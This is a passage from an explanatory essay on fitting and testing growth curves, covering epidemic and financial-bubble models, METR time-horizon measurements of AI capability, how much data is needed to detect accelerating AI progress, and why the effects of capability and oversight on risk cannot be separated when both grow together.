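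These differences greatly affect forecasts. If an outbreak has 100 cases and is growing by 10 per cent a day, an exponential model gives about 2,000 cases after thirty days. With a p of 0.59 and the same starting growth rate, the total is about 700.

A low p can result from patients having limited contacts, people becoming more careful, or health workers already isolating patients. The curve alone can't separate these causes, although only caution and isolation are responses to the epidemic. Epidemiologists also often restrict p to values up to 1, which creates a small downward bias because, if the true value is 1, errors can only lower the estimate. That bias is too small to explain an average of 0.59.

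The equation describes cumulative cases, but fitting it to cumulative counts is a mistake. Aaron King and colleagues showed this in 2015 with simulated outbreaks and data from the Ebola epidemic. Each cumulative total includes all earlier cases, so a chance excess of ten cases in week two remains in every later total. Standard methods treat the totals as independent observations, so the estimates can be biased and the stated uncertainty is far too small.

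Fitting a line to cumulative counts can make an estimate look much more precise than it is, even for a steady outbreak. Suppose new cases of a disease occur independently, at an average of ten a week, for 20 weeks. The slope of a straight line fitted to the cumulative total estimates the weekly average with a true standard error of about 0.8, but the usual formula gives about 0.15. A nominal 95% confidence interval would therefore contain the true value only about 30% of the time.

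The remedy is to fit the number of new cases each week, using a Poisson or negative binomial likelihood. The model's expected number for a week is the increase in X over that week, so the equation doesn't have to change. King and colleagues also recommend models with random transmission, because a chance infection early on leads to further infections later. Cumulative totals of accidents or data breaches need the same treatment, because they are so smooth that almost any growth curve looks like an excellent fit.

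### Bubbles in financial markets

Sornette and his colleagues have used critical times to forecast the ends of financial bubbles, periods in which prices rise because buyers expect further rises. In their model, the logarithm of the price is

A + B(t_c − t)^m + D(t_c − t)^m cos(ω log(t_c − t) + ψ)

with B negative and m between 0 and 1. The price stays finite at t_c, but its slope becomes infinite. The cosine adds oscillations that become faster as t_c approaches, with each cycle shorter than the last by a constant factor. Such oscillations are called log-periodic because they are regular in the logarithm of the remaining time. Johansen and Sornette used the same kind of oscillation in their fit to population.

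In principle, the oscillations locate the critical time much better than the smooth curve does. If a price peaks at 0, 4 and 6 months, the second gap is half the first, so later peaks should come at 7 and 7.5 months, and the gaps shrink to zero at the critical time, 8 months. But if noise delays the third peak by half a month, the same calculation gives a critical time of 10.7 months, and if the peak comes half a month early, it gives 6.4 months.

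The model has seven parameters: A, B, D, m, t_c, ω and ψ. Fitting them is difficult because many separate combinations fit the data better than any nearby combination, so a search can stop at any of them. In 2013 Vladimir Filimonov and Sornette rewrote the formula so that a computer searches over only three parameters and calculates the other four directly. This made the search much more reliable, but it didn't change the number of parameters or the information in the data.

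David Brée, Damien Challet and Pier Paolo Peirano (2013) found that the quality of the fit depends strongly on some combinations of parameters and barely at all on others, including the critical time. In tests on artificial data that resembled the 1987 crash in Hong Kong, they judged the crash date borderline predictable and considered the published forecast windows too narrow. Prices also resemble random walks, which can look like a few slow oscillations around any smooth trend.

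The forecasting record is mixed. In January 1999, Johansen and Sornette forecast that Japan's Nikkei index would recover from a 14-year low to about 20,500 within a year. They used a version of the formula in which oscillations slow down after a critical time. The index finished 1999 near 18,900, a rise that few observers had expected.

Using similar methods in 2002, Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou forecast that American share prices would recover until early 2003 and then fall severely until the first half of 2004. The S&P 500 instead rose about 40 per cent between March 2003 and the middle of 2004. In July 2009, Sornette's group forecast that a bubble in Chinese shares would most likely end between 17 and 27 July. The Shanghai index peaked on 4 August and lost more than a fifth of its value by the end of August.

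Three forecasts can't establish a success rate, especially when the forecasters choose which markets to write about. A fair test would need every forecast the method produced, including false alarms, and a comparison with how often markets fall by a similar amount in randomly chosen windows.

### Faster than any exponential, without a critical time

All these estimates of a critical time assume a particular form for the feedback or for the curve. Ord, whose interest is in AI systems that help to design their successors, asks what happens if growth depends on X in some other way. For any rule dX/dt = f(X) with f always positive, the time needed to reach infinity from X₀ is

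∫ dX / f(X), from X₀ to infinity

There is a critical time only if this integral is finite. When f(X) is X^p, the integral is finite for every p above 1. When f(X) is X log X, the integral is log(log X), which increases without limit, though extremely slowly, so X never reaches infinity in finite time.

If dX/dt = X log X, then log X increases at a rate equal to its own value, so it grows exponentially. Doubling log X squares X, so X takes the same time, 0.69 units, to go from 10 to 100 as from 100 to 10,000. Its growth rate rises forever, but X never reaches infinity in finite time, because that would take infinitely many squarings, each taking the same time. If the logarithm in the rule is raised to any power above 1, however slightly, X again reaches infinity at a finite critical time.

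Ord points out that a critical time also requires the time for one round of feedback to shrink toward zero. For population, that would mean parents having children at ever younger ages, without limit. If each round takes at least a fixed time, growth can be faster than exponential but can't become infinite at a finite date.

Data over a limited range may not distinguish X log X from a power law. Between X = 10 and X = 1,000, the growth rate under X log X triples, from 2.3 to 6.9 per unit of time. A researcher who compared those two points would estimate a p of 1.24 and forecast that X would become infinite 0.6 units of time after reaching 1,000. Under X log X, X would be about 320,000 at that time.

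## Telling exponential from faster-than-exponential growth in AI capability

For AI capability, forecasts based on exponential growth and on growth with a critical time diverge within a few years. Most attempts to choose between them use the time horizon, a measure that the nonprofit METR calculates from tests of AI models. The series is short, and its latest values, which matter most for the shape of the curve, are the least certain.

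### METR's time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR estimates how long an expert takes on each task, has the model attempt the tasks, and fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. The suite used until late 2026 had about 230 tasks, mostly in software, that take people between a second and more than 20 hours. A model typically attempts each task eight times. In a note from March 2026, METR gives a formula for the curve that is equivalent to

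P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the probability of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same curve as the one for success thresholds, with h as the capability and t as the threshold. Setting P to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h / 4^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon about 70 minutes, so β is near 0.6.

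METR first estimated, from models released since 2019, that the horizon doubled every seven months, but estimates from recent models put the doubling time near four months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, growth is now about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Growth will probably slow again once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, takes up a sizable share of spending on computing.

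A single exponential can't produce both growth rates. Two exponentials in succession can, and neither has a critical time.

### Eight curves on four measures

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from the research organization Epoch AI, compares eight curves by how well they predict later data on four measures of capability. The measures are the logarithm of METR's horizon, Epoch's own Capabilities Index, and two other indices, one combining several mathematics benchmarks and one based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code. All four scales are roughly logarithmic, like Elo ratings, so a straight line on any of them means exponential growth in some underlying strength.

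The eight candidates were a straight line, a line with at most one break, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that bend upward. Reasoning models, which appeared in late 2024, write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Only one candidate, a hyperbola, has a critical time. If the logarithm of the horizon grows quadratically with time, the horizon eventually outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every date.

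Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, predicted all the later points, then added one observation and repeated this. The main score was the average error over the six months after the last fitted point. On three of the four measures, accelerating curves predicted better than a single straight line fitted to data from 2023 onward, but separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models did best overall. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others.

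On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions. This benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let them use outside tools. Recent training has not focused on such conditions, so the acceleration may be limited to the kinds of programming and mathematics that companies train for. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change of slope reliably.

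The result for the other three measures is good evidence that progress sped up, but only weak evidence for a feedback exponent above 1. Two straight lines describe a change in how companies build models, and neither line requires capability to speed up its own growth. The split also relies on hindsight, since a forecaster in August 2024 would have had no second line to extend. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure. Epoch counted a curve among the best if it beat the winner in at least 5 per cent of trials, each of which left out a small part of the data.

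### Four shapes that fit equally well

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reaches a more skeptical conclusion with a Bayesian model, which starts with a probability distribution for each unknown, called the prior, and updates it with the data. The model assumes that a task's difficulty depends on the logarithm of the time a human takes to do it, plus a random amount because tasks of equal length are not equally hard. It also assumes that the ability of AI models follows one of four curves over time. The table gives the mean date, with a 95% interval, at which each curve reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years. One forecast of AI progress uses 125 years as the threshold for automated coding.

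| Ability over time | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

The four curves fit almost equally well. Their log-likelihoods on held-out data differ by at most about 6 points, but their forecasts for the longer threshold differ by up to two and a half years, and the S-curve almost never reaches it. The intervals are also too narrow because the model treats the human times as exact.

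A fifth curve had a critical time, but the estimated date barely moved from the prior. The data contained almost no information about that date, so any estimate would have come from the analyst's assumptions.

This finding is compatible with Epoch's. The main reanalysis uses only models from METR's January 2026 update, and those begin at roughly the point where the trend became steeper. Epoch's data start in 2023 and cover both sides of the change. A straight line can therefore fit the recent period as well as any other curve, even though progress was slower before it. The reanalysis also scores each curve by leaving out one observation and predicting it from all the others, including later ones. This tests how well the curve fills gaps in the data, while Epoch tested forecasts.

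### Errors in minutes and errors in logarithms

Which curve fits better can depend on whether errors are measured in minutes or in logarithms of minutes. If a curve gives two minutes for a model whose horizon is one minute, it is wrong by a factor of two, but the squared error in minutes is only 1. A 10 per cent error for a model with a horizon of 160 minutes gives a squared error of 256. A least-squares fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, while a fit on logarithms gives every model equal weight.

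In 2025 a post on an online forum fitted two curves to METR's horizons on different scales and seemed to show that the horizons were heading for a critical time, t_c. Using data for AI models up to OpenAI's GPT-5, it fitted a hyperbola, with the horizon proportional to (t_c − t)^(−q), to the horizons themselves and an exponential to their logarithms. It then compared the errors on the original scale, where the hyperbola with q = 1 had a third of the exponential's squared error. When a reader refitted the exponential on that scale, its total error was 0.107, compared with 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2.

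The post's results already pointed toward an exponential. The fit kept improving until the exponent q = 1/(p − 1) reached 40, which corresponds to p = 1.025, close to the exponential case of p = 1. The critical date also depended heavily on q. It was November 2025 for q = 1, May 2026 for q = 2, November 2026 for q = 3 and December 2027 for q = 5. The first three dates have passed, and horizons are still finite.

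The refitted exponential doubles every 4.5 months. Extended to February 2026, it gives a horizon of about 5.6 hours, less than half of METR's value for Claude Opus 4.6. Growth was therefore faster than this exponential predicted, unless METR's value is too high.

Fitting a curve to minutes rather than to their logarithms can also make growth seem to be leveling off. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models, the last of them GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. Growth on the fitted curve begins to slow at its inflection point, on 6 June 2025. The mean squared error was 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because they fitted the S-curve to minutes while METR fitted its exponential to logarithms. They also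 acknowledge that they tested the curve only on the data used to fit it. They present a plateau as a plausible alternative to exponential growth rather than as a forecast.

Later measurements contradict this S-curve. After its inflection point, an S-curve is above half its ceiling. METR had estimated a horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so this curve's ceiling had to be below about five and a half hours. Less than three months later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached at least 16 hours (95% interval 8.5 to 55 hours). METR changed its tasks in between, but even if the change had raised all values by half, the ceiling would be only about eight hours.

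Ge and colleagues also fitted a model in which total capability is the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 and June 2026. This model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and flattens afterwards, so measurements from the spring of 2026 can't rule it out.

### How far the newest values can move

METR corrected an error in its method in March 2026. The fitting procedure had included a penalty on steep slopes, which made all the success curves too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve crosses 50% success at a longer task length, so removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Other reasonable choices of method have larger effects. The table shows METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon of any model at the time.

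| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, a better test result lowers the estimated horizon. The logistic curve gives failure on a very short task a probability near zero, so a few careless failures make the fitted curve shallower and move the 50% point to longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and the horizon is shorter.

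About 15 per cent of the tasks are public, and leaving them out lowers the horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by 40 per cent. Almost all of the drop comes from a few tasks in RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research problems, which shows how strongly a handful of tasks can affect the newest horizon. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate.

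The human times are also noisy. METR calculates that 80 per cent of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR adjusts for this noise by adding more noise to the data and extrapolating back to zero noise, so the adjustment is very uncertain.

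One late value can determine whether a fit shows acceleration or a slowdown. Suppose nine models appear at three-month intervals and their horizons double exactly every four months. If a correction lowers the last value by 40 per cent, a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons still gives a doubling time of 4.3 months. A quadratic fitted to the same logarithms gives 5.7 months at the end of the series, so progress seems to be slowing. If the correction instead multiplies the last value by 1.67, the quadratic gives 3.1 months and progress seems to be accelerating.

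Most of METR's alternative methods lower the recent values and change earlier ones less. If the lower values are right, part of the recent acceleration came from the measurement method.

Errors that affect all models equally are less harmful, because they move the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) adjusted the human times for failed attempts and uncertain estimates. Allowing for failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. One untested possibility is that METR assigned stronger experts to harder tasks, in which case the error would grow with task length and affect the trend.

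The 80% horizon is even less certain. For the newest model then in the data, the Bayesian reanalysis estimated about 5 minutes for a randomly chosen task, while METR estimated 42 minutes. In a reply, a statistician who works with METR reported that a similar Bayesian model gave values about twice METR's for recent leading models.

Human time may also be an uneven scale for AI ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If ability improved at a constant rate, the horizon would rise quickly through the flat region and then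 slow down. If the horizon instead grew exponentially through this region and beyond it, ability would have to be accelerating. Whether growth is exponential therefore depends partly on whether one measures the time horizon or the underlying ability.

Another argument for a critical time doesn't rely on the shape of the trend. The post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* considers the slope β, which has become shallower in newer models. If an AI's success rate falls no faster with task length than a human's, there may be no length at which the human has the advantage, and a horizon measured against human performance could become infinite. However, the trend in slopes across all companies became statistically significant only when Claude Opus 4.5 was added. METR's tests also give a reason to doubt the trend in slopes, because a version with the same slope for every model predicted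 held-out tasks better than one with separate slopes.

### Measurements from late 2026

When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new suite as nearly saturated. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so METR could give only a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview.

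Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a further update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This counts against the model by Ge and colleagues that flattens after July 2026.

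Progress was weaker on tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support Epoch's warning that its finding might not apply to tasks whose answers are hard to check automatically.

METR also found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos followed by growth at the old rate, and that the steeper slope is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

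This is the second increase in slope in about two years, after the one Epoch linked to reasoning models. Straight lines fitted to successive short stretches of a hyperbola would get steeper in this way, but two unrelated improvements in how companies train models would produce the same pattern.

The exponent for test scores may not apply to work inside companies. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites data on real research tasks at OpenAI, where the 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. These data cover only four months at one company.

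### How much data a test needs

Measurement error limits how small a departure from exponential growth the horizons can reveal. Suppose 12 models are spaced evenly over two years, and the horizon doubles three times a year on average, for a 64-fold rise. If each value has an independent 95% interval of a factor of two either way, the curvature is significant only if growth speeds up from about 1.3 to 4.7 doublings a year. The smallest detectable feedback exponent is then about 1.3. If the independent errors are half as large on the logarithmic scale, it is about 1.14. METR's published intervals are often a factor of two either way, but part of that error is shared by all models and would not hide the curvature.

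Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculate how much data an observer would need even without measurement error. In their model, progress consists of separate improvements that arrive at random times, and each multiplies capability by 1 + h. Under exponential growth, improvements arrive at a constant average rate. With p above 1, each improvement raises that rate by the same factor, and the logarithm of the rate increases by

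ℓ = (p − 1) log(1 + h)

The observer records n waiting times between improvements and then decides which kind of growth produced them. After k improvements, the logarithms of the two possible rates differ by kℓ. One waiting time reveals little about this difference, because random waits vary about as much as their average. For small differences, it adds about (kℓ)²/2 to the expected logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Over n waiting times the total is

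(ℓ²/2) × (0² + 1² + 2² + … + (n − 1)²) ≈ ℓ²n³/6

For a given error rate, the total evidence must reach the same size whatever the value of ℓ, so n³ must grow as 1/ℓ², and n as ℓ^(−2/3). For a 5 per cent chance of error under either hypothesis, Li and colleagues derive n ≈ 3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3) for small ℓ. The evidence grows as n³ because each further improvement adds another waiting time, and later waiting times are more informative than earlier ones. If the two rates differed by a constant ℓ, the evidence would grow only as n, and the number of improvements needed would grow as 1/ℓ².

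Their examples use a p of 1.39, based on published estimates of returns to AI research, and an initial doubling time of about 4.5 months. If each improvement doubles capability, ℓ is 0.39 × 0.693, or 0.27, and the formula gives a minimum of 7.6 waiting times. The exact minimum is nine, because the chance of error is 6.4 per cent with eight waiting times and 3.3 per cent with nine.

Each doubling takes on average 2^(−0.39), or 76 per cent, as long as the one before. Nine doublings, which raise capability 512-fold, therefore take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) months on average, which is 17.3 months with unrounded values. Under exponential growth they would take about 40 months. The infinite series of doublings takes 19.0 months in total, so on average 1.7 months remain when the observer can tell which kind of growth it is.

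| Each improvement raises capability by | Improvements needed | Average months until the decision | Average months left (5–95% range) | Capability at the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 (9.4–10.8) | 3.6 times the start |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 (4.4–6.9) | 17 times |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 (0.9–2.8) | 512 times |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 (0.1–0.6) | 100,000 times |

When progress comes in many small steps, the observer gets a warning while most of the time remains. To reach a decision, the observer needs log capability to grow by n log(1 + h), which increases roughly as the cube root of log(1 + h). Li and colleagues treat h as a free parameter because nothing in the record of AI progress measures it directly. The months in the table illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts.

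The test also favors the observer in several ways. The observer knows the initial rate and the exact value of ℓ under acceleration, and only two kinds of growth are possible. Acceleration, if it occurs, starts with the first observation. The observer sees every improvement and the exact time it arrives, and decides only once, after a fixed number of improvements. Checking after each improvement would create more chances for a false alarm, so it would require a stricter standard.

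An observer who doesn't know the initial rate would probably need about 1.59 times as many improvements, though Li and colleagues have not proved this. In the example with doublings, that is about 14 instead of nine, and the average time left falls to about two weeks. If ℓ could be any positive number, no fixed number of observations would be enough, because a small enough ℓ can't be distinguished from zero. Real observers see model releases and test scores rather than individual improvements. A less detailed version of the same record can't reveal more than the full one, but other evidence, such as information from inside a company, might.

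### The remaining time stays uncertain

Even if we knew that p is above 1, the critical time would still be uncertain. Li and colleagues prove that, in their model, the relative uncertainty about the remaining time never shrinks, even if the observer knows every parameter. This is because each improvement multiplies all future rates by the same factor, so the process continues exactly as it would have from the start, only faster. The random waits between improvements are also memoryless, so the time already spent waiting doesn't help predict when the next improvement will come.

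For improvements that double capability, the average remaining time is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 5–95% range of 2.1 to 7.1.

| Expected time to the next doubling | Average time left | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 months |
| 1 month | 4.2 months | 2.1–7.1 months |
| 1 week | 4.2 weeks | 2.1–7.1 weeks |

Measured in months, the range narrows, but its upper end is always about 3.3 times its lower end. Smaller steps give a lower relative uncertainty, which also stays constant. If each improvement adds 1 per cent, the standard deviation is 4 per cent of the average time left, compared with 37 per cent for doublings.

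Anyone preparing a response must therefore act on the current doubling time rather than wait for a precise date. Suppose a safety measure takes 12 months to put in place and needs a 95 per cent chance of being ready before the critical time. If each improvement doubles capability, work has to begin while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. In the example, the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, when there is already a 14 per cent chance that the critical time will arrive within a year.

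The model also produces oscillations like the log-periodic ones that Sornette's group used to estimate when financial bubbles end, because every improvement rescales the process by the same factor. But if each improvement doubles capability, the oscillation averaged over many histories is about 3 parts in 10¹⁵, too small to see. It reaches 11 per cent only if each improvement multiplies the rate of progress tenfold.

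More data can reduce uncertainty about p. But the closer p is to 1, the longer the wait, and uncertainty near p = 1 makes long waits likely enough that the average is infinite, even if p is certainly above 1. For illustration, Li and colleagues assign p a distribution that matches one published range for returns to AI research, and consider only the cases above 1. Ignoring the randomness of individual improvements, they find a median wait of 17.3 months, but a 15 per cent chance that the wait exceeds five years and a 7 per cent chance that it exceeds ten.

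## Why the effects of capability and oversight cannot be separated when both grow together

The risk exponent α describes how capability affects risk when oversight stays the same. But oversight often grows too. Companies that build more powerful systems tend to hire more safety staff, and larger cities have more police. If capability and oversight both grow steadily, a record of incidents shows only their combined effect, so many different pairs of values for α and the oversight exponent γ fit the record equally well.

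### A ridge of equivalent exponents

When capability grows at a steady rate g_C and oversight at a steady rate g_O, risk grows at the rate αg_C − γg_O. The incident record determines this rate but contains no other information about α or γ.

In the invented data, capability doubles every year. Suppose that oversight grew by half every year, from 1 to about 5.1. In base-2 logarithms, the yearly growth is 1 for capability, 0.585 for oversight and 1.51 for incidents, so

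α − 0.585γ = 1.51

The pairs (α, γ) = (1.51, 0), (2.09, 1) and (2.68, 2) all satisfy this equation and predict the same number of incidents in every year. If we plot the likelihood as height above the (α, γ) plane, these pairs lie along a level ridge that extends indefinitely.

If oversight can't increase the number of incidents, γ is at least 0 and α is at least 1.51, so an exponent fitted without an oversight term is a lower limit on α. This limit may not hold for recorded incidents, because extra inspectors may find cases that would otherwise go unnoticed, which can make γ negative.

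Comparisons between units also cannot separate α from γ if larger units have more oversight. For example, the frequency of data breaches grew as the 0.6 power of a company's market value. If security spending is proportional to market value, that 0.6 equals α − γ. For a given security budget, breaches could then be proportional to market value (α = 1, γ = 0.4) or grow as the 1.6 power of market value (α = 1.6, γ = 1).

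A flat record is just as ambiguous. The steady number of data breaches up to 2015 could mean that attackers and defenders canceled each other out, as Edwards and colleagues suggested, or that neither had much effect.

### What the net trend can predict

Each pair of exponents gives the same forecast as long as capability and oversight both keep growing as before, but the forecasts diverge when either one departs from its trend. The table shows how many incidents each pair predicts for year six of the invented data, after about 200 in year five.

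| In year six | α = 1.51, γ = 0 | α = 2.09, γ = 1 | α = 2.68, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability doubles, oversight grows by half | 570 | 570 | 570 |
| Capability doubles, oversight doubles | 570 | 430 | 320 |
| Capability doubles, oversight stays the same | 570 | 850 | 1,280 |
| Capability stays the same, oversight grows by half | 200 | 130 | 90 |

A government considering a freeze on its inspection budget needs to know whether to expect 570 incidents or 1,280, but it can't tell from five years of steady growth. It also can't tell how much oversight would stop the increase. If capability doubles each year, oversight would have to grow 4.3-fold each year to keep incidents constant if γ is 1, and 2.5-fold if γ is 2. If γ is 0, no amount of oversight would be enough.

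If the forecast in the first row proves accurate year after year, it can also give people false confidence in the model behind it, including its value of γ. Every pair of parameter values on the ridge makes the same forecast, so its accuracy does not favor one pair over another.

### Exact and approximate ridges

Statisticians call a parameter structurally unidentifiable if even unlimited, noise-free data could not determine it. α and γ are structurally unidentifiable when growth is exactly steady. A hundred years of perfect incident counts would determine α − 0.585γ more precisely but would not narrow the range of possible values for either α or γ. Raue, Kreutz and colleagues, in *Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models*, point out that solving this problem requires a new kind of measurement, because refining existing measurements doesn't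 help.

A parameter is practically unidentifiable if the data could determine it in principle but are too few or too noisy. This is the usual situation with real data, because growth is never perfectly steady. If ρ is the correlation between log C and log O, including oversight in the fit multiplies the standard error of α by

1 / √(1 − ρ²)

| Correlation between log C and log O | Standard error multiplied by | Incidents needed to restore the original precision |
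|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 5 times as many |
| 0.99 | 7.1 | 50 times as many |
| 0.999 | 22 | 500 times as many |
| 1 | infinity | no number is enough |

The logarithms of capability and oversight can have a correlation of 0.99 even when oversight grows unevenly. This happens, for example, if oversight in the five years is 1, 1.8, 2.1, 3.6 and 5, which is growth of 80, 17, 71 and 39 per cent. With these values, a Poisson fit to the invented counts gives an α of about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0 to 2.8, and a γ of −0.2, with an interval from −2.7 to 2.4. The data are therefore compatible both with very effective oversight and with oversight that makes matters much worse. Reducing the standard error of α to its original 0.10 would take about 15,000 incidents instead of 306.

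Errors in measuring oversight make this worse. In this example, oversight typically departs from its trend by about 9 per cent, and only these departures help to separate γ from α. If the oversight figures also contain random errors of 9 per cent, about half of the variation around the trend is noise, and the estimate of γ shrinks by half on average. The estimate of α also falls. If the true values were α = 2.09 and γ = 1, the fit would give about α = 1.8 and γ = 0.5. Noisy records of oversight therefore make oversight look less effective, and capability less dangerous, than they are.

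### Finding the ridge with a profile likelihood

Profile likelihood, which gives an interval for the critical time t_c, can also reveal a ridge in the likelihood. The profile for γ comes from fixing γ at a series of values and refitting the other parameters at each one. The 95% interval again contains every value of γ whose profile log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum.

| γ held at | Best α, steady oversight | Loss of log-likelihood | Best α, irregular oversight | Loss of log-likelihood |
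|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 0 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 0 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

With steady oversight, the profile is completely flat, which indicates structural unidentifiability. The α values beside it trace the ridge, so they show which parameters compensate for each other. With irregular oversight, the profile has a peak, but the log-likelihood falls so slowly on either side that values from −2.7 to 2.4 remain plausible.

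Raue and colleagues call a parameter practically unidentifiable only if its interval is infinite in at least one direction. By that definition, γ is identifiable in the irregular data, because its interval runs from −2.7 to 2.4. For a policy decision, though, that interval is hardly better than an infinite one. *Practical unidentifiability of a simple vector-borne disease model* applies the term to any shallow profile and acknowledges that the cutoff is a matter of choice.

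The usual standard errors can miss the problem because they come from the curvature of the likelihood at its peak, and the likelihood may level off farther away. Raue and colleagues show this with a model of how a signal travels from a cell's surface to its nucleus. The standard error implied that the rate at which a protein enters the nucleus was at most 4.4 times the best estimate, but the profile likelihood gave no upper limit because any faster rate fitted the data about equally well.

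Four other parameters of that model had flat profiles. The experiments measured proteins only in arbitrary units, so the data determined certain products of parameters but not their individual values. A simulated measurement of one absolute concentration made all four structurally identifiable, although one still had an unlimited interval. In the risk model, a reliable outside estimate of γ would similarly determine α. If experiments showed that γ is 1, the estimate of α from the invented data would be 2.09.

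### How a prior can hide the ridge

Bayesian methods give an answer even on a perfectly flat ridge, because they combine the likelihood with a prior. Suppose an analyst starts with independent normal priors for α and γ, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and data from steady growth then fix α − 0.585γ at 1.51. The posterior, or updated distribution, for α has a mean of 1.82 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The uncertainty about α has halved, but this depends on the prior for γ, because the data fix only the combination of the two exponents.

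A second analyst with the same data has a prior for γ centered on 2 instead of 1, and estimates α at 2.25, also with a standard deviation of 0.25. Both models fit the data equally well, and the difference between the two estimates of α comes entirely from the priors.

*The Bayesian Way* (2025) calls a parameter unidentifiable if the likelihood doesn't depend on it once the other parameters are known, a definition that goes back to the statistician Philip Dawid. Here, γ has no effect on the likelihood once α − 0.585γ is known. The first analyst's estimate of γ still falls from 1 to 0.5, because risk grew faster than the prior predicted and, under that prior, weak oversight explains part of the difference. A posterior can therefore differ from its prior even when the data cannot identify the parameter.

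Raue, Kreutz and colleagues (2012), in *Joining Forces of Bayesian and Frequentist Methodology*, found that an apparently neutral prior can also mislead. They studied a model of a hormone binding to its receptor, in which four parameters were structurally unidentifiable and two were practically unidentifiable. Flat priors without limits would not have given a valid posterior, so they restricted every parameter to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁵. One rate had a best-fitting value of about 0.016, but most of its posterior probability lay above 1 because the likelihood, though lower there, leveled off over a very wide range. After they added more data, the posterior moved close to the original best fit.

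They recommend computing the profiles first, collecting more data until the parameters are identifiable, and only then relying on Bayesian sampling. A simpler check is to repeat the analysis with several priors and see whether the answer changes.

### Which restrictions slowed the epidemic

A dispute about COVID-19 shows how much estimates can depend on such assumptions. In June 2020, Seth Flaxman and colleagues at Imperial College London published estimates of how much self-isolation, social distancing, bans on public events, school closures and lockdowns had each reduced transmission in 11 European countries. Their model inferred the reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects, from deaths, and allowed that number to change only when a new restriction began.

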